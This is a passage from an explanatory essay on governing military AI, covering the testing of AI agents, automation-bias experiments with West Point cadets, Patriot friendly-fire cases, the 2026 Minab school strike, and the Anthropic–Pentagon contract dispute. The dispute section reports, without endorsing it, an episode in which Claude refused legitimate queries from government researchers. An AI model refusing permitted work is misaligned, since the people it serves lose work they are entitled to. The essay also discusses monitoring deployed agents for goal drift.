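| A person can supervise it | Its speed and complexity leave the operator less time and understanding |

An agent's memory creates a difficulty for rules that require a new test whenever software changes, as Directive 3000.09 does for weapons. An agent that has spent a month storing notes about a campaign has changed, but nobody has altered its code, so nothing prompts a new test. The directive does not cover agents that only advise, but a similar rule written for them would have this gap.

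Richard and colleagues explain the damage using an assurance case, the reasoning that justifies confidence in a system. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the claim might be that an agent will not propose targets outside a set area, and the evidence might be 500 test runs in which it never did. The argument is that the agent in the field works like the one in the tests. If a unit connects the agent to a new database, the claim and the evidence stay the same, but the argument no longer holds. An official who only checked that the testing had taken place would still find nothing wrong with the file.

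The paper proposes making narrower claims that testers can support, instead of certifying an agent as safe for battle management. Testers would define the missions the agent may take on, judge its whole chain of steps as well as its final answer, and measure how much its behaviour varies from run to run. Engineers would build some limits into the software so that it blocks forbidden actions while the agent is running. The paper cautions that some of the methods this requires are not mature.

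Some evidence can come only from real use. Richard and colleagues therefore want militaries to field agents in stages, monitor them, watch for drift in their goals and regularly remeasure their performance. The decision to field an agent would never be final. Where testers can't get the evidence, a named official would be responsible for the remaining risk, and the approval would expire under conditions set in advance.

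The paper reviews published methods and does not test any agent, and militaries may have better methods that they keep secret. It lists human supervision among the weakened assumptions but does not assess ways to repair it, because that would require experiments on people. This omission matters a great deal for American policy. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it launched Agent Network. By the paper's reasoning, the Pentagon could test the network extensively and still not know how it will behave in a war.

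Testers also need access to the model. The Air Force told GAO that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A contract can require more disclosure. But money and access would solve only part of the problem, because not even the developer can yet fully explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer.

### Cuts to the operational test office

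Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. In late May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its government staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. In his memo, he put the savings at more than $300 million a year and said the cuts would remove redundant work.

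The services' own test organisations still carry out operational testing, but the order reduced the number of people who could check their results without answering to the officers who wanted the weapon. It also came at an awkward time for AI, because an agent of the kind Richard and colleagues describe would need testers for as long as it was in use, while a missile that passes its tests may need little further attention until its next major upgrade. An organisation that intends to field more such agents with half as many independent evaluators will probably have to rely more on suppliers and on the units themselves.

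Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that militaries don't have to choose between responsibility and effectiveness. He told Military Times that good testing tells operators what a system can and cannot do, so they know when to use it. This argument is persuasive for a system that will be in service for years, but less so for a unit that needs a new jamming-resistant drone this week, because the benefit of a three-week test may come after the battle.

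### How West Point cadets used a machine's advice

If testing cannot settle how a system will behave, the next safeguard is the person who checks its output. There is little evidence on how prone soldiers are to automation bias, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran an experiment with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Horowitz is the former official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, and Samotin works at the academy.

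In May 2025 the researchers emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. Each cadet had to identify a military target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Abandoning a correct answer because a machine disagrees is automation bias, and rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine is algorithm aversion. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier study.

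The West Point cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public, and their trust better matched the quality of the advice. This is encouraging evidence against the assumption that military habits of obedience will carry over to software. Either result had been plausible, since officers who want speed might trust a machine too readily, but West Point also teaches all its cadets about AI and gives them a strong personal reason to learn its faults.

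But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training, as the authors acknowledge. The cadets had chosen a military career and passed a demanding selection process. They were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and they took the survey later, when more people had used AI. The samples are also fairly small. On a single yes-or-no question, a gap of less than about seven percentage points between groups of this size could easily be chance, and dividing each group by type of adviser makes the estimates less precise.

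The conditions were also easy. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, no one was waiting for a strike, and no superior was counting targets. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what new officers can do when they have time to think than of what a tired staff would do after approving targets all night. A useful follow-up would test serving targeting staff over a long shift, with a quota and a few planted errors.

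Better software can weaken the human check. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program is wrong about 10 targets in every 100 and a wary officer catches half of the errors, so five get through. An improved version is wrong about one in 100, but the officer has come to trust it and catches only a tenth of its errors. Fewer than one error per 100 targets now gets through, so the improvement is still well worth having. However, nearly all the protection now comes from the software, and the officer would be little help if an enemy found a way to deceive it.

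Officers who approve a machine's proposals can also make what researchers call errors of omission, in which a person does not act because no alert appeared. If the software does not flag a clinic beside a target, an officer who checks only what is on the screen will probably miss it too. Requiring a human signature would not help with this, but requiring officers to consult a separate map of protected sites would.

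Distrusting a system can be as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Training officers only to doubt software could make such mistakes more likely. They need to learn when a particular system is reliable, and instructors can't teach that until the system has been tested.

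Kahn and colleagues also dispute part of the usual account of Lavender, Israel's program for scoring suspected militants. They think early reports that officers had only seconds for each decision were probably wrong, and that the way Lavender was used reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, changing those levels would have made more difference than training the officers who used it. The right remedy depends on which account is correct, and that is hard to determine from outside.

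The effect of a new rule also depends on how many staff a unit has. Before 2026, according to research that the paper cites, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Many of the 2,000 did routine work that software can do better. Some could also have noticed that a building had changed its use, and a rule that keeps a human in charge does not make up for their absence.

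### Unsanctioned tools and India's Akashteer

The audit and the experiment both concern systems that a military has chosen to use. A memo from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses unsanctioned use, in which personnel use AI tools that nobody has approved for the task. For instance, a staff officer might use a commercial chatbot to summarise reports because the official program is slow or blocked. An approval process cannot review these tools if nobody submits them. The official count of 378 AI uses probably also misses some cases for more ordinary reasons, since Pentagon officials believe the true number is higher.

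A commander can forbid unapproved AI tools in a single order. Obedience will depend on whether the network blocks them and whether troops have an approved tool that works nearly as well. Providing that tool may be the more effective measure, particularly in wartime, when an officer with a deadline has a strong reason to ignore the ban and little fear of an inspection. Unlike a private phone, an approved tool also leaves a record.

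According to the same memo, the Indian Army's Akashteer system entered service before its procedures were complete. Akashteer links air-defence radars with gun and missile units so that they share one picture of the sky. India used it against Pakistani drones and missiles in May 2025, and Indian officials credited it with a large part in the defence. A force expecting an attack could reasonably choose the network that works better, even if its procedures are unfinished and a worse network's are complete.

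The risk is that crews fill the gaps themselves. Two batteries might adopt different habits for handling an aircraft that the system cannot identify. When headquarters issued a common procedure, it would have to retrain crews who already had a method that worked for them, which is often harder than training beginners. Retraining is harder still after a success, because a crew that has just shot down an attacking drone will want to know why it should change.

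### What money and orders can speed up

Slow implementation can reflect leaders' priorities as well as a shortage of time. The Pentagon authorised the Responsible AI Division's seven empty posts in 2023, and even a slow hiring process could have filled most of them by 2026. Leaders gave priority to other work and then to a restructuring. An order from the secretary could change those priorities at once, although the new staff would still need clearances and time to learn the job.

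| Part of implementation | What an order or money can do quickly | What still needs time |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Issue a charter and fix a schedule of meetings | Building enough trust for services to share their failures |
| Staff | Fund posts, lift a hiring freeze, borrow experts | Clearances and experience of real operations |
| Testing | Buy computers and run thousands of simulations at once | Evidence from the field, and new methods for agents |
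| Software limits | Send the same limit to every copy overnight | Checking that the system cannot get round it |
| Operator training | Pay for instructors and make the course compulsory | Practice with a system's real mistakes |
| Compliance | Require logs and send inspectors | Enough cases to tell a bad habit from bad luck |

Limits built into software are probably the fastest safeguard to put into practice. If a program refuses to propose any target inside a marked hospital compound, the rule takes effect when the update arrives, and no officer has to remember it. This works only for rules that an engineer can state precisely, which excludes "exercise appropriate judgement" and any rule that depends on whether a van belongs to a militia or a civilian.

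Money helps less with collecting evidence from the field. A unit that uses an agent five times a day would need 60 days to collect the roughly 300 error-free results needed to rule out a 1 per cent error rate. Ten units could do it in six days if all their agents behaved alike. But agents that remember their work will learn different things in each unit, so testers would have to check how far the agents had diverged before they could safely combine the results.

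The supply of instructors also limits how quickly operators can be trained. If 2,000 operators each need a week-long course in which instructors plant errors in the software's advice, four teams of instructors teaching classes of 25 would need 20 weeks to train them all. Doubling the number of teams would cut this to 10 weeks, but the new instructors would first have to learn which errors the system really makes, and hardly anyone would know that in the first weeks of a war.

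## How quickly evidence of failure reaches those who set the rules

Instructors can't warn crews about a system's errors, and officials can't change the rules to address them, until somebody finds those errors. Someone first has to notice that an attack went wrong. Investigators then work out whether the machine, the operator or the data caused the error, and report their findings to a person with authority over the rule. That person decides on a remedy and issues the change. Issuing the change can take an hour, but the earlier steps sometimes take years.

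How soon a force notices a mistaken strike depends largely on whom it hit. A battery that shoots down a friendly aircraft usually finds out the same day, because the aircraft does not return. A crew that bombs the wrong building in enemy territory may never find out, because the explosion destroys much of the evidence and nobody from the crew's side can visit the site or talk to survivors. A force can still assign staff to look for such mistakes, as the NATO-led force in Afghanistan did with its tracking cell.

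Finding the cause is harder, because different faults can produce the same wrong target. The software may have misread a clear picture, the officer may have dismissed a warning, or the database may have been ten years old. To tell these apart, investigators need to know which software version was running, what data it held and what the operator saw. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, did not routinely run data recorders, apparently for fear that they would cause malfunctions. Nobody could fully reconstruct the engagements afterwards.

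People who know what happened may also have reasons to keep quiet. Areej writes in Homeland Security Newswire that if a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, responsibility could lie with the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model or the authority that certified it. Each can wait for another to admit fault, and secrecy makes this easier because few outsiders can check. Reformers have proposed a shared repository of AI incidents, but it would help only if people filed honest reports.

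Even a finished correction can arrive too late. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A report by Congress's auditor, reprinted in part by The Register (2004), blamed a software fault in the Patriot battery that should have intercepted the missile. The Army had learned of the fault from Israeli data two weeks before the attack. Programmers had a corrected version ready within days, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

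### Two aircraft in ten days

The closest precedent for a failure of military AI comes from the Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but it classified objects in the sky and could attack them. In semi-automatic mode it fired only if an operator authorised the shot, while in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it.

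According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, thought the mode unsuitable for the lower, more crowded sky where Patriot operates. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, reported that the United States and its allies flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days over Iraq, while Patriot batteries had only nine enemy ballistic missiles to engage.

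On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Batteries could fire at such missiles in self-defence, and this one fired, killing both airmen. Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

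On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the battalion's fire only wanted to prepare, and told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker was searching for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

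Central Command, which ran the war, described the decision differently. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, its summary said that operators believed they had detected a real threat and that the command centre ordered two launches. If Hawley is right, the remedy for the first shootdown contributed to the second by turning a routine order into an order to fire. By Central Command's account, the crew meant to shoot and the false track was the main problem.

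The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No battery fired again in the campaign. A ballistic missile can arrive before a crew gets permission, so the order made Patriot practically useless, but luckily for the Americans, no more missiles came.

Both corrections were fast because they only withdrew permissions. The first took at most ten days, the time between the shootdowns. The second made friendly pilots safer but left the troops whom Patriot was protecting more exposed, a risk the force could accept because Iraq had few missiles left to fire. An army under daily bombardment might have had to leave the automatic mode on.

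### Fourteen years of retraining

The Army identified part of the deeper problem within months. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied."

The formal inquiries took longer. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in May 2004, about fourteen months after the Tornado was lost. The board thought Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The Defense Science Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board posted a summary in March 2005 and kept the full report classified.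 Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18.

The task force often lacked the data to determine exact causes, but it found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, and that many training exercises had already exposed this. Its members were "puzzled" that nobody had mustered enough support to fix the system. People had noticed and reported the fault, so the delay was in deciding to fix it.

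Exercises are also unlikely to reveal rare failures. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,500. At that rate, an exercise with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only a 5 per cent chance of producing a shootdown, so the Army could have run several exercises without seeing a shootdown.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that Hawley's team briefed Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, in October 2004, eighteen months after the second shootdown. The team had begun its study that year, after Vane asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The team traced the errors to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but operators' training never covered this, and the Patriot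 community taught crews to trust the system without question.

Hawley had warned of much of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the war, one of the Army's investigators told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army's board of inquiry also criticised the training, but it recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order on 2 April, for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought that was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against any punishment. If the inquiries had blamed only that officer, the Army would have had less reason to look at the training.

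The Army added oversight to firing decisions, developed new software to address many of the problems, and taught crews to question how the system had classified an object. But by 2017, Hawley wrote, courses were not much longer, the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley had argued this case for 25 years and was not a neutral judge, though he knew the system far better than most outside critics. His account is plausible partly because the remaining remedy, keeping operators in one job for longer, is so inconvenient for the Army, which would have to change how it manages careers.

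### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had been part of the compound. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest account. It reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

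Other counts differ somewhat. Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April (120 pupils, 26 teachers and ten others), according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Iranian officials had earlier claimed between 168 and 180. The Pentagon has not published a count.

Satellite images showed that by 2017 the school and the base had separate entrances and walls between them, and images from 2018 showed play markings on the ground. An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. Seven years later, that database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

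Some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the strike that American forces were responsible. Within about a week, two officials had told Reuters that investigators thought this likely (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). The official process then slowed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Hegseth announces a formal investigation, with no deadline | 13 |
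| 19 June | Press reports describe the investigation as in its final stages | 111 |
| 13 July | Lawmakers demand the findings | 135 |
| 17 September | UN investigators find reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime | 201 |
| 15 October | Bloomberg reports a plan to hold the findings until after the November elections | 229 |
| 4 December | No public release of the findings | 279 |

A general from outside Central Command leads the investigation, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The June and July entries come from KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) and Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but in October the Pentagon still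 called it ongoing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

Although the report was kept from the public, the people who write targeting rules may have read its findings in the summer and changed classified procedures since. CNN separately reported in July that the military had finished the first two phases of its damage assessment within a week but had never authorised the third, which is meant to establish what went wrong. If that is right, it is more worrying, because the military may not have looked for causes at all. These details appear in Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* covers the same CNN report.

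The Pentagon has also been slow to report its findings on American deaths. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army briefed their families in mid-November, more than eight months later, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Army's investigation report is nearly 400 pages long, with more than 50 blanked out. According to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the report concludes that the Army made "every effort" to protect the soldiers and offers little on what to improve.

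Soldiers' sworn statements in the same file contradict that conclusion. Several described failed attempts to get a counter-drone system, and one recalled hearing that it was "not a priority" for the site, according to WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*. The investigators had this evidence, but little of it appeared in the conclusions that senior officers were most likely to read.

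### What is known about the part AI played

The database already wrongly listed the school as a military building when staff loaded the site, with other potential targets, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. The site became a recommended target for the first day, but published accounts do not make clear whether Maven's AI or a person ranked it. No public evidence establishes that an algorithm made the original mistake.

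Officials involved in the investigation allege that staff relied on the software too much. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting weaknesses in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since Maven may have worked as the contract specified while its users relied on a check that nobody had built.

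The allegation is credible but unconfirmed. It comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished report, and officials might find it easier to criticise colleagues for trusting a program than to criticise senior leaders for ordering strikes on so many targets so quickly. The same officials say Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The extra hours would have helped only if someone had used them to check a recent image of the site.

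Most of the people whose job was to do such reviews had gone. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration had cut the civilian-harm programme and fired inspectors general, who investigate failures inside government departments. Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because planners had not involved it. Such reviews were routine in recent years but never compulsory, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the error.

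After the strike, Palantir did not wait for the report before adding a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags facts that might rule it out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published an independent test. The standby order of 2003 is a reason to want one, because a quick fix can change how people use a system in ways its designers did not expect. Staff who expected Maven to catch stale intelligence before it had this function may trust it even more now.

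### How fast unreviewed strikes pile up

Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The Pentagon counted 13,000 in the first weeks, according to a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic.

Suppose the force kept up the first day's pace for a week, 1 per cent of the targets were wrong, and each reviewer could properly examine four strikes a day, picked at random. All of these figures except the pace are invented.

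| Reviewers | Strikes reviewed in a week | Backlog after a week | Wrong targets found, on average | Wrong targets still in the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 6,972 | 0.3 | 69.7 |
| 10 | 280 | 6,720 | 2.8 | 67.2 |
| 250 | 7,000 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Ten reviewers would find ten times as many errors as one, but at the first day's rate the backlog would still grow by 960 strikes a day. The first day was probably exceptional. If the 13,000 targets were spread evenly over five weeks, there would be 2,600 a week, and ten reviewers would still fall behind by 2,320 a week.

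A lower error rate would reduce the harm but make the errors harder to detect. If only one target in 1,000 were wrong, seven would be wrong in the first week, and ten reviewers would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one. Delay also allows errors with a common cause to recur. If a single outdated database produced all 70 errors in the first example, each additional week at that pace would add another 70.

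As with Lavender's list, a random sample could still warn a commander. Three errors in 280 strikes would suggest a true rate between 0.2 and 3 per cent, which may be enough to justify pausing strikes on one type of target. The sample would not show where the other 67 wrong targets were, or who had died there.

### Could logs and automated checks expose errors sooner?

Software may catch targeting mistakes better than a larger staff would. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could reduce mistakes, according to NDTV. For example, they said, software could automatically check each target against public maps, and a person could review any anomaly. Such a check might well have flagged the school in Minab, because it operated openly and had its own website.

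In the example with 70 wrong targets, suppose a check flagged 350 of the 7,000 targets, including 56 of the wrong ones. Ten reviewers working from that list would find about 45 errors in the week, instead of the three they would find by choosing targets at random. One reviewer with the list would find four or five. The check could also run before the strike, when finding an error saves the people at the site.

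Digital logs would help investigators find the cause. A good log records the software version, the data behind a recommendation and how long an officer spent looking at it. Such a log might have allowed investigators in 2003 to settle what the officer meant to order and what the crews saw on their screens. A headquarters could also notice within a day that one officer was approving each name in 20 seconds, and ask why.

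The check in the example still misses 14 wrong targets, and staff may examine those less carefully because the check didn't flag them. A new clinic may not be on any map, and an enemy could mark an arms depot as a school. Logs can show that an officer opened an image but not whether the officer understood it, and they don't record how many people died.

Somebody with authority also has to see the result. The analyst's 2019 note was already digital, but for seven years it stayed in a system with no link to the targeting database.

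## Who outside the chain of command can hasten or block a change

Some of the people with a say over military AI are outside the chain of command. Companies choose what to sell and on what terms, legislators write laws and budgets, judges can suspend an official's decision, and allied governments decide which operations their troops may join. They act at very different speeds. In February 2026 an AI company rejected a Pentagon ultimatum in two days, and a court suspended the Pentagon's response a month later. In November, members of Congress were still negotiating over AI rules that a Senate committee had approved in June.

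### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's large language model, in 2024. The most detailed account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote it, ruled mostly for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the facts she set out.

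Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for commercial customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare." Both limits were in place in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Hegseth's January memorandum then required "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have violated it.

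On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

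The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed a formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within two days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

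### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two places. Most of the dates for the Washington case come from Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the last comes from Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

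| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington | 10 |
| 26 March | Judge Lin suspends the measures before her | 27 |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the other exclusion | 40 |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | 181 |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit upholds the other exclusion, 2–1 | 210 |
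| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 228 |
| 18 November | Government opposes a rehearing | 264 |

The courts reached different results mainly because the laws define risk differently. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do so, and held that officials had unlawfully punished it for publicly criticising them. The 2018 law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

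Two of the three Washington judges decided that this broader definition requires no bad motive, writing that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive or subversive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it disagreed with the secretary.

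The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is still in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat it as an active requirement. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident forecast.

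Both courts ruled on how officials may treat a supplier. Neither had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for autonomous weapons, or whether Claude is good enough for them. The war also made the Washington judges more cautious. In April they weighed their reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" against what they saw as a contained financial risk to one company.

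### Who should decide what a model may do?

The Pentagon's main argument was that a company should have no veto over military operations. Michael wrote in March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to respond. Another objection to a company veto is that voters can't remove the company's chief executive.

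Anthropic said it based its limits on testing. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He accepted that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

There is little evidence that Anthropic could shut down Claude in mid-battle. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, so the company could not enforce them technically. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

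The D.C. Circuit found a better argument for the Pentagon, that a future Claude might refuse work the Pentagon considers lawful, since a military will want new versions and Anthropic shapes each one through training. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one government agency. By Judge Lin's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The episode shows that a model can refuse legitimate work for reasons its users didn't expect, but it is poor evidence of sabotage.

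Before the ban, the Pentagon's spokesman had said the Pentagon wanted neither of the disputed uses, according to the radio station WFMD. He called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement." The dispute was therefore largely about who could change the limits later. Allowing "any lawful use" leaves the limits to statutes, which Congress controls, and to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite, whereas a limit in the contract would have lasted until Anthropic agreed to lift it.

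A developer knows more than its customer about how often a model fails, which gives it a good claim to part of the decision, but a government has a better claim to decide whether a country should have autonomous weapons at all. Anthropic's limit involved both reliability and that broader question. If reliability was the only problem, better test results should eventually remove the limit, but the company also said that giving up its limits would erode its founding purpose.

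Michael later described the dispute more broadly, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Lin's ruling describes only two remaining restrictions, and Michael did not explain the difference.

The refusal also shows that one supplier can block little on its own. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the government cut Anthropic off, so the Pentagon had another supplier. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater."

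### What NSPM-11 changes for suppliers

In June the president's memorandum NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's side of this argument general policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) quotes the memorandum's main clause, which directs agencies to use their contracts to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system.

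The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and agencies can do this in two ways. In a termination for default, the government treats the company as having broken the contract and can make it pay the extra cost of a replacement. A termination for convenience requires no fault, and the government normally pays for work already done. A supplier that fears termination for default has a strong reason not to voice its objections.

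A company can still refuse to sign a contract with these clauses, and once its model is in service it can warn the Pentagon about a fault. But it cannot withdraw or change the model, which protects troops from a supplier that changes its mind. A safety fix therefore has to wait for an official to accept it, so its speed depends on whether anyone in the Pentagon has time to read the warning.

### Why a model takes months to replace

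Some civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon was given six months to stop using it, although Trump and Hegseth were at least as angry with Anthropic as anyone at the Treasury.

Much of the difference comes from whether the model is built into other products. An office worker who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to another one. Defence contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon, and trade associations told Judge Lin's court that their members would have to re-engineer some of those products. Staff would probably also have to rewrite instructions and checks they had tuned to Claude, since another model may fail in different ways.

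The replacement needs approvals as well. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared for classified work. A company that already has clearance can start much sooner, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers still test each new model before operational use. They can't treat even a new version of Claude as an ordinary software update, because it is a separate model that has to replace the old one.

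The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, when the Pentagon still had the software it had just promised to remove. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities."

A military could shorten this delay by keeping a second model tested and ready. NSPM-11 already directs agencies to draw on many suppliers. But a spare model costs money and takes up testers' time even if nobody needs it, and staff who have never worked with it will still be slow in the first weeks.

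### Congress and the yearly defence act

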